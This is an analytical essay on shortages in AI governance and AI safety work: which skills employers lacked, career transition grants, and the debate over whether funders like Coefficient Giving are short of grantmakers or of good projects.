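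Hazell gives little explanation of why each skill matters, but an example shows why hardware expertise does. Suppose two countries agree to limit the training of powerful models. Neither will trust the agreement unless it can check how the other is using its chips. One possible method, which 80,000 Hours describes, is for each chip to prove its identity and location by sending signed messages to a registry. The chip would store its signing credentials in a protected area, so a smuggler or a cheating government would have to extract or forge them to fake a message. The diplomats negotiating the treaty would need someone such as an engineer from Nvidia or TSMC to judge how difficult that would be and what the feature would cost to build.

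Evaluations raise a similar problem for domestic law. A government can forbid the release of models that would help someone make a weapon, but it can't enforce the rule unless somebody can tell which models would. Engineers have to build the tests, and people who understand how models might go wrong have to decide what to test for. Some tests need a biologist, because a machine learning researcher who gets a detailed answer about a virus from a model may not know whether it is dangerous or standard textbook material.

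Lawyers are useful even when everyone agrees on the aim. If rival AI companies promised each other to delay releases until their models had passed a safety test, a competition authority might treat the promise as collusion. An antitrust lawyer could advise on which kinds of cooperation are legal. A liability lawyer deals with whether the developer, the company that adapted the model or the user pays when it causes damage. The answer affects how careful developers are before release.

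Hazell spoke to "numerous" experts but doesn't report how many, what he asked them or how many of them wanted each skill, so a reader can't tell whether a profile reflects the needs of ten employers or one. He also doesn't rank the profiles, so it's unclear whether the field lacked economists as badly as it lacked hardware engineers.

Hazell also meant the list to attract applicants for Open Philanthropy's career development and transition funding, which gave grants to individuals who wanted to study or change careers. People who didn't want a grant could fill in a short form so that he knew about them. The list therefore describes people whom a grant might help move into AI governance, not necessarily those whom employers found hardest to hire.

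Most of the profiles describe people with years of experience, and only the writer's profile is clearly open to a beginner. This fits a change in Open Philanthropy's grant programme, which launched in 2020 mainly to pay for graduate study and was called the "early-career funding program". Shortly before Hazell's post, Open Philanthropy changed the name and explicitly invited people later in their careers, although it still expected to spend a large share of the money on graduate study.

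At around the same time, another forum writer held semi-structured interviews with a small number of people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI labs, and talked to two more people about technical work. All the employers wanted people who could develop policy, which meant turning a general aim into a concrete proposal that a government or company could carry out. They found such people scarce because few can judge whether a policy would do more good than harm and also know what a particular official would have to do to put it into practice.

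Hazell and the employers interviewed both valued hardware engineers, security specialists and machine learning researchers. But Hazell mostly names professions, while the employers wanted a mix of abilities that no profession guarantees. In technical work too, organisations could contract out a well-defined question but lacked people who could take a vague one, such as how well developers will be able to train AI across many scattered sites, and work out exactly what to investigate.

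The interview study is more open about its method than Hazell's post, but its evidence isn't much stronger. The sample was small, and the writer warned that employers interested in a kind of person might not have a job for one soon. A reader pointed out that the needs depend on the country, since someone highly qualified to develop policy in Britain may be quite unqualified to do it in the United States. Still, the two posts agree on several technical skills, which is some reason to believe the shortages were real.

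### Evidence that people changed careers

The most direct evidence that the 2019 post influenced anyone is a comment under it from a Google employee. He wrote that because of the post he had applied for a six-month internal rotation as a security engineer, and that he would start the following Tuesday. Another reader later asked how the change had gone and where he had ended up, but the thread has no answer, so it is unknown whether he went on to protect an AI lab or a biosecurity group.

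The post may have had a wider effect through career advisers. In April 2023, 80,000 Hours made information security one of its priority paths, the careers it ranks highest for social impact. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* gives reasons similar to those in the 2019 post, including the danger of theft and the value of the skills in other jobs, and links to the post as further reading.

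A link doesn't show that the post caused the decision. Before publishing, Zabel and Muehlhauser had discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours staff, who were already considering research into the career. In the four years between the two posts, many people at key organisations, particularly AI labs, also told 80,000 Hours that security roles were important and hard to fill. It might well have reached the same conclusion without the post. Zabel and Muehlhauser probably had some influence, if only through those early conversations.

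One response to Hazell's Open Philanthropy list was less encouraging. An engineer with a purely technical background commented on the forum copy that he thought he matched the first profile the funder was asking for, the one about chips. He planned to apply for a grant, but he found policy "really hard to navigate" and didn't know which skills to learn or which opportunities to try. He wanted a mentor, and good applicants seemed to be flooding the relevant fellowships. Someone working on the problem replied that the routes into technical AI governance were "still quite nascent".

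Comments like these can't show how many people changed careers, because most people who act on a post never report back, and those who try and fail have even less reason to. They also can't show who would have changed careers anyway. Finding that out would require comparing them with the applicants the funder turned down, as it would for Horizon's fellows.

The recipients profiled in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* are better documented, though the funder naturally chose to profile people who had done well. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree in machine learning and now tests advanced models at the UK AI Security Institute. Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law to AI governance research and began a doctorate at Cambridge. He closely resembles the lawyer on Hazell's list, but the list can't have prompted him to apply,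 because he received his grants in 2020 and 2021. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology start-up, now works on biosecurity evaluations for AI developers and governments. He estimates that the grant sped up his move by several months, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than making the move possible.

### What became of the grants

Open Philanthropy recommended $6,725,013 in career development and transition grants from 2022 to 2024. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began a few weeks of joint evaluation of applications with BlueDot, but kept the final decision. The programme moved to BlueDot in September, although Coefficient Giving's page, which mentions the joint evaluation, describes applications as open "until further notice".

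People can still get money to change careers, but on different terms. According to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, the nonprofit offers $20,000 to $200,000 for a full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity, and has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants. The average is about $63,000, less than a third of the lowest salary in the usual range for counterintelligence jobs at AI companies. Recipients send weekly progress updates and must return any unspent money if they find a full-time role. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a doctorate, because it thinks most people have more direct routes into the work. Souly and Abungu both used their grants for degrees, and would have to ask for an exception today.

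## Whether people or money are short

Paying people to change careers makes most sense if the field lacks people more than it lacks money. In November 2024 Muehlhauser said this was true of AI policy work that engages conservatives, which he called especially urgent and neglected. Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress, while most people in AI policy were left of centre, as were most of their contacts. He invited anyone who wanted to start a right-of-centre group to apply for funding. Millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but after years of searching his team had found only a few opportunities that met its standard for funding.

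Critics replied that opportunities were lacking because of the funder's own limits. When Jason asked, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, though he described the boundaries as fuzzy. Habryka said the other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy recommended, so people had a strong reason not to start working with the political right. He estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, including for his own team, and Habryka conceded that he knew much less about AI governance than about the rest of that giving.

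Muehlhauser replied that his team had consistently helped such work find funding, and that Good Ventures itself paid for plenty of contact with Republicans, for instance through Horizon's fellows. Habryka still thought Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do the work, partly because of its own earlier choices.

The unspent money doesn't show whether capable founders are scarce, because the funder would receive few good proposals either if they didn't exist or if they existed but expected a refusal. A donor could learn more by publicly setting aside a fixed sum for conservative groups and seeing who applied. Muehlhauser's invitation in a comment thread was a weak version of this, since he couldn't promise that any donor would accept his recommendation.

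### The request for grantmakers

In May 2026 Muehlhauser argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the funders themselves were short of people. Dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people could find and check projects for them. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone to AI grants in 2026. A new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Even so, Coefficient Giving routinely closed hiring rounds with fewer hires than it had planned.

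The AI teams were also doing more active grantmaking, because they expected transformative AI sooner and hadn't received good applications to fill many of the gaps they saw. For example, Muehlhauser wanted someone to start a credible scorecard of AI companies, and he wanted more specialised outside auditors. Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals to free staff for active grantmaking, though he would have preferred to do both.

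Active grantmaking takes more staff time per dollar because the grantmaker does work that an applicant would normally have done. When an established group asks for a renewal, the grantmaker can look at its results, question its leaders and recommend a larger sum. To create a group, the grantmaker must study an area well enough to see what is missing, write a plan, find someone who could carry it out and persuade that person to leave a job. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes a grantmaker who travelled abroad and convinced a researcher to leave a company and help run an AI safety organisation. A failed search takes just as long and produces no grant. Even when a search succeeds, the new organisation usually can't spend as much as an older one and needs more help.

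Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, adds that grantmakers are very busy and may not know anyone suitable to lead the project. Kim, who was developing a course for new grantmakers, would have different people judge projects and founders, so that someone with a good idea wouldn't need to be the right person to run it. Kim uses the Institute for Progress as a case study because it openly invites project proposals.

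Hazell had made a similar case for more grantmakers in March 2026, after leaving Coefficient Giving for a smaller funder, the Astralis Foundation. He had regularly seen his old team reject or delay proposals that plausibly met its funding standard, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. This is better evidence of a staff shortage than the size of the budget is, because it describes work that more staff could have done.

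### What the ratios show

Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world investigated and recommended AI safety grants full-time. He had low confidence in the estimate, which took him 20 minutes. He expected these people to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. At $1 billion, each would direct about $17 million to $33 million on average.

These are large sums for one person, but they are a poor measure of workload because grants vary so much in size. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, two of its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Split evenly, that is more than $35 million per grantmaker for a single organisation.

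Marcus Abramovitch, a forum reader, estimated that there are about 28 full-time AI safety workers for each grantmaker. He extrapolated from earlier counts to about 1,400 workers and assumed 50 grantmakers. If an average organisation employs ten people, each grantmaker has fewer than three organisations to look after. He expected one person to handle many more, especially as renewals for proven groups should be quick. Many of the 1,400 don't need grants because they work for AI companies or governments.

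A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong one to use. The grantmaker proposed comparing the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them, since much of the job is to bring new people in. The grantmaker added that renewals can also take time when they involve helping with strategy or an important hire. Abramovitch objected that nearly anyone could be counted as a potential worker, so the proposed ratio would always seem to show a shortage. He also argued that if good projects were scarcer than money, perhaps some grantmakers should leave to run projects.

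The grantmaker was right that a count of existing workers misses the value of adding new ones, but gave no alternative figure. Abramovitch's last point is harder to answer, because the same capable person might be able to either make grants or found an organisation. Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders were scarce too, but said grantmakers could find more by spending more time searching. Which job would do more good therefore depends on how many good founders one grantmaker recruits in a year. Another reader, who had done some work for an incubator, guessed that founding one organisation yourself usually does more good than getting others to found a couple.

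### Good organisations that could use more money

The blogger Scott Alexander asked why good organisations still lacked money if it was plentiful. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits temporary grantmakers, sometimes including Alexander, who investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it is harder than it looks, the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing harm and should stop.

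Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why an organisation his colleagues rated highly might still have a funding gap.

| Why the gap remains | What is short |
|---|---|
| The organisation wants a wider mix of donors | Money from other donors |
| More spending would do some good, but not enough per dollar to clear the funding bar | Sufficiently good uses of money |
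| Its needs grew soon after its last grant, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months | Grantmakers' time |
| It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion | Grantmakers' time |

More grantmakers would help in the last two cases. They wouldn't help an organisation whose plans fall below the bar. If an organisation wants other donors, they would help only by persuading those donors to give. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five on Alexander's list, most of them within the past year, so the list doesn't show that Coefficient Giving was neglecting them.

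Muehlhauser also said that, as far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made nearly all its grants in response to applications. By contrast, he said his team would probably spend at least half of the time gained from the new hires on strategy and active grantmaking. This is his best answer to Alexander, because a method for choosing among existing groups doesn't create missing ones. But it doesn't explain why Coefficient Giving couldn't also hire temporary staff to clear its queue of renewals.

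### Applicants, suitable applicants and managers

Alexander's second complaint was that the job adverts didn't make clear how much experience applicants needed. In March Hazell had told him that the main shortage was of relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. If so, Alexander wrote, the adverts should say this, because thousands of clever people were putting effort into applications and then being turned away. He had stopped urging friends to apply.

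Muehlhauser didn't fully agree with Hazell's comment. He said that senior and specialist posts required experience, but that generalist grantmaking often suited recent graduates, and he named four people his team had hired at that stage, including Hazell. Hazell then clarified that grantmakers didn't have to be senior, though senior people were much scarcer. He added that being bright and wanting to help wasn't enough. In September a commenter wrote that all four of Muehlhauser's examples had gone to Harvard or Oxford, and that graduates of other universities might want to know this before applying.

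The round soon had plenty of applicants. On 13 May Muehlhauser said Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied. In late June a commenter posted what appeared to be the rejection email for these jobs, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications, though the comment is the only evidence for the email. Coefficient Giving had advertised at least ten jobs across five teams. If there were ten, 1,500 applications would be roughly 150 for each.

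The 1,500 applicants may include fewer than ten whom Coefficient Giving wants to hire, so it doesn't follow that the bottleneck is imaginary, as the commenter concluded. But if the figure is right, another general appeal for applicants would probably achieve little, and it would take up applicants' time. In its job advert, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the funder strongly encouraged people to apply even if they doubted they were qualified. If each of 1,500 applicants spent four hours on the process, they spent 6,000 hours in total, or about three years of full-time work.

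A reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't make an offer to the runner-up when a strong candidate declined. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that it wouldn't hire anyone below a high bar for fit, partly because managers' time was scarce. Others thought this a poor reason to leave millions of dollars unspent, and his own figures lend them some support. If a manager who would otherwise move $50 million a year in grants spends a fifth of that time supervising a weaker hire who moves $30 million, the team loses $10 million in grants from the manager and gains $30 million from the hire.

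The high bar therefore makes sense only if weaker hires would move much less money or make much worse grants. In March, Hazell had given a reason to fear bad grants. A manager can review a researcher's paper before publication, but can't check a grantmaker's judgement about whom to fund as quickly. Another commenter said the funder's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. A bad grant can do lasting harm, whereas unspent money can still be granted a year later, though it may do less good if transformative AI is close.

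Managers may be the hardest to find. Muehlhauser said his team could take on only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced staff to manage them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring across the field, reports that Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, while Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. Its author guesses that teams might lose quality if they grew faster. A grantmaker interviewed for the review pointed out that senior people who become grantmakers usually leave important work behind, so hiring them partly moves the shortage elsewhere. As its author warns, the review relies heavily on posts by Coefficient Giving's staff, so it provides only weak independent support for Muehlhauser's view.

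Funders could also save staff time by investigating each grant less thoroughly. When a reader suggested this, Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already less demanding than a year earlier. By September, a typical grant at Coefficient Giving needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

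### Whether active grantmaking works

In July 2026 Aaron Scher asked when a funder would ever say that it had enough grantmakers. He argued that the need depends on how many strong applicants there are and how much money is available. If strong applicants are plentiful and money is scarce, a funder needs a few people to choose well. If both are plentiful, it may want more staff to handle the volume and avoid harmful projects, though it could instead fund applicants more readily. If both are scarce, grantmakers might do better to raise money or work on the problems themselves.

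Scher thought the field had plenty of money but too few strong applicants. In that situation, another grantmaker is valuable mainly if they can bring about good projects that wouldn't otherwise exist. He expected this to be very hard, because in his experience most attempts to build a field are. He wanted much more evidence that it worked before he would consider a grantmaking job.

The published evidence is thin. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" and said that much of it came from finding founders outside his colleagues' immediate networks, but he named none of them. Hazell pointed to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that grew out of a student side project. Open Philanthropy gave that project $250,000 in 2019. MATS began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and now trains around 100 people at a time. But the students had started the project themselves,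 so its growth is better evidence for funding projects early than for recruiting founders.

80,000 Hours describes two cases that come closer. In one, Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant led it to go ahead. In the other, Coefficient Giving gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks they would probably have gone elsewhere if it had responded more slowly.

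These cases make it plausible that grantmakers sometimes cause good projects to happen. They can't show how often, because the people who made the grants chose the examples, and Hazell says many of the best successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish. Coefficient Giving could largely answer Scher, without naming anyone, by publishing how many founder searches it has begun, how many led to an organisation and how many of those organisations were doing useful work two years later.

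### Career advice and the latest giving

80,000 Hours has used Muehlhauser's argument in its career advice. In August 2026, it recommended AI safety grantmaking as possibly the best way for well-suited people to have a social impact, and quoted his estimate that a new hire would move more than $30 million. It expected the field to need dozens more grantmakers even if annual giving only doubled. It was also franker than the job advert about the obstacles to getting in. Even entry-level jobs are hard to get, there is little formal training, and most people first need to learn about AI safety in another role.

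The 80,000 Hours page mostly repeats the funders' view, so it isn't an independent check on the claim. 80,000 Hours wrote the page because several funders had told it they were worried about finding enough staff. It also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder and used to employ the page's author.

The advice also assumes that the money will keep coming. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic did so in November, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. But Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80%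 of their value within two years. He suspects that Moskovitz and other existing donors are heavily exposed to AI as well. After such a crash, the field might have more grantmakers than it could use.

For now, giving is growing very fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It had also made more than $150 million in biosecurity grants so far in 2026, up from $65 million in 2025.

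Much of the recent growth came from existing staff spending less time on each investigation and making bigger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Granting some of the money that Muehlhauser feared would sit in an account therefore depended as much on a faster process as on new colleagues. But Coefficient Giving says staff time is still the main limit on its impact. It is "hiring aggressively", especially for experienced people who can set strategy and build programmes, and gives Watney's appointment as an example.

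A funder can also rely on another organisation's staff. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would provide $2 billion for malaria work and let GiveWell make the grants. Coefficient Giving could do something similar in AI safety by giving a large sum to Longview or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It would have to accept those organisations' judgement about which grants were good enough, and they would need enough grantmakers.
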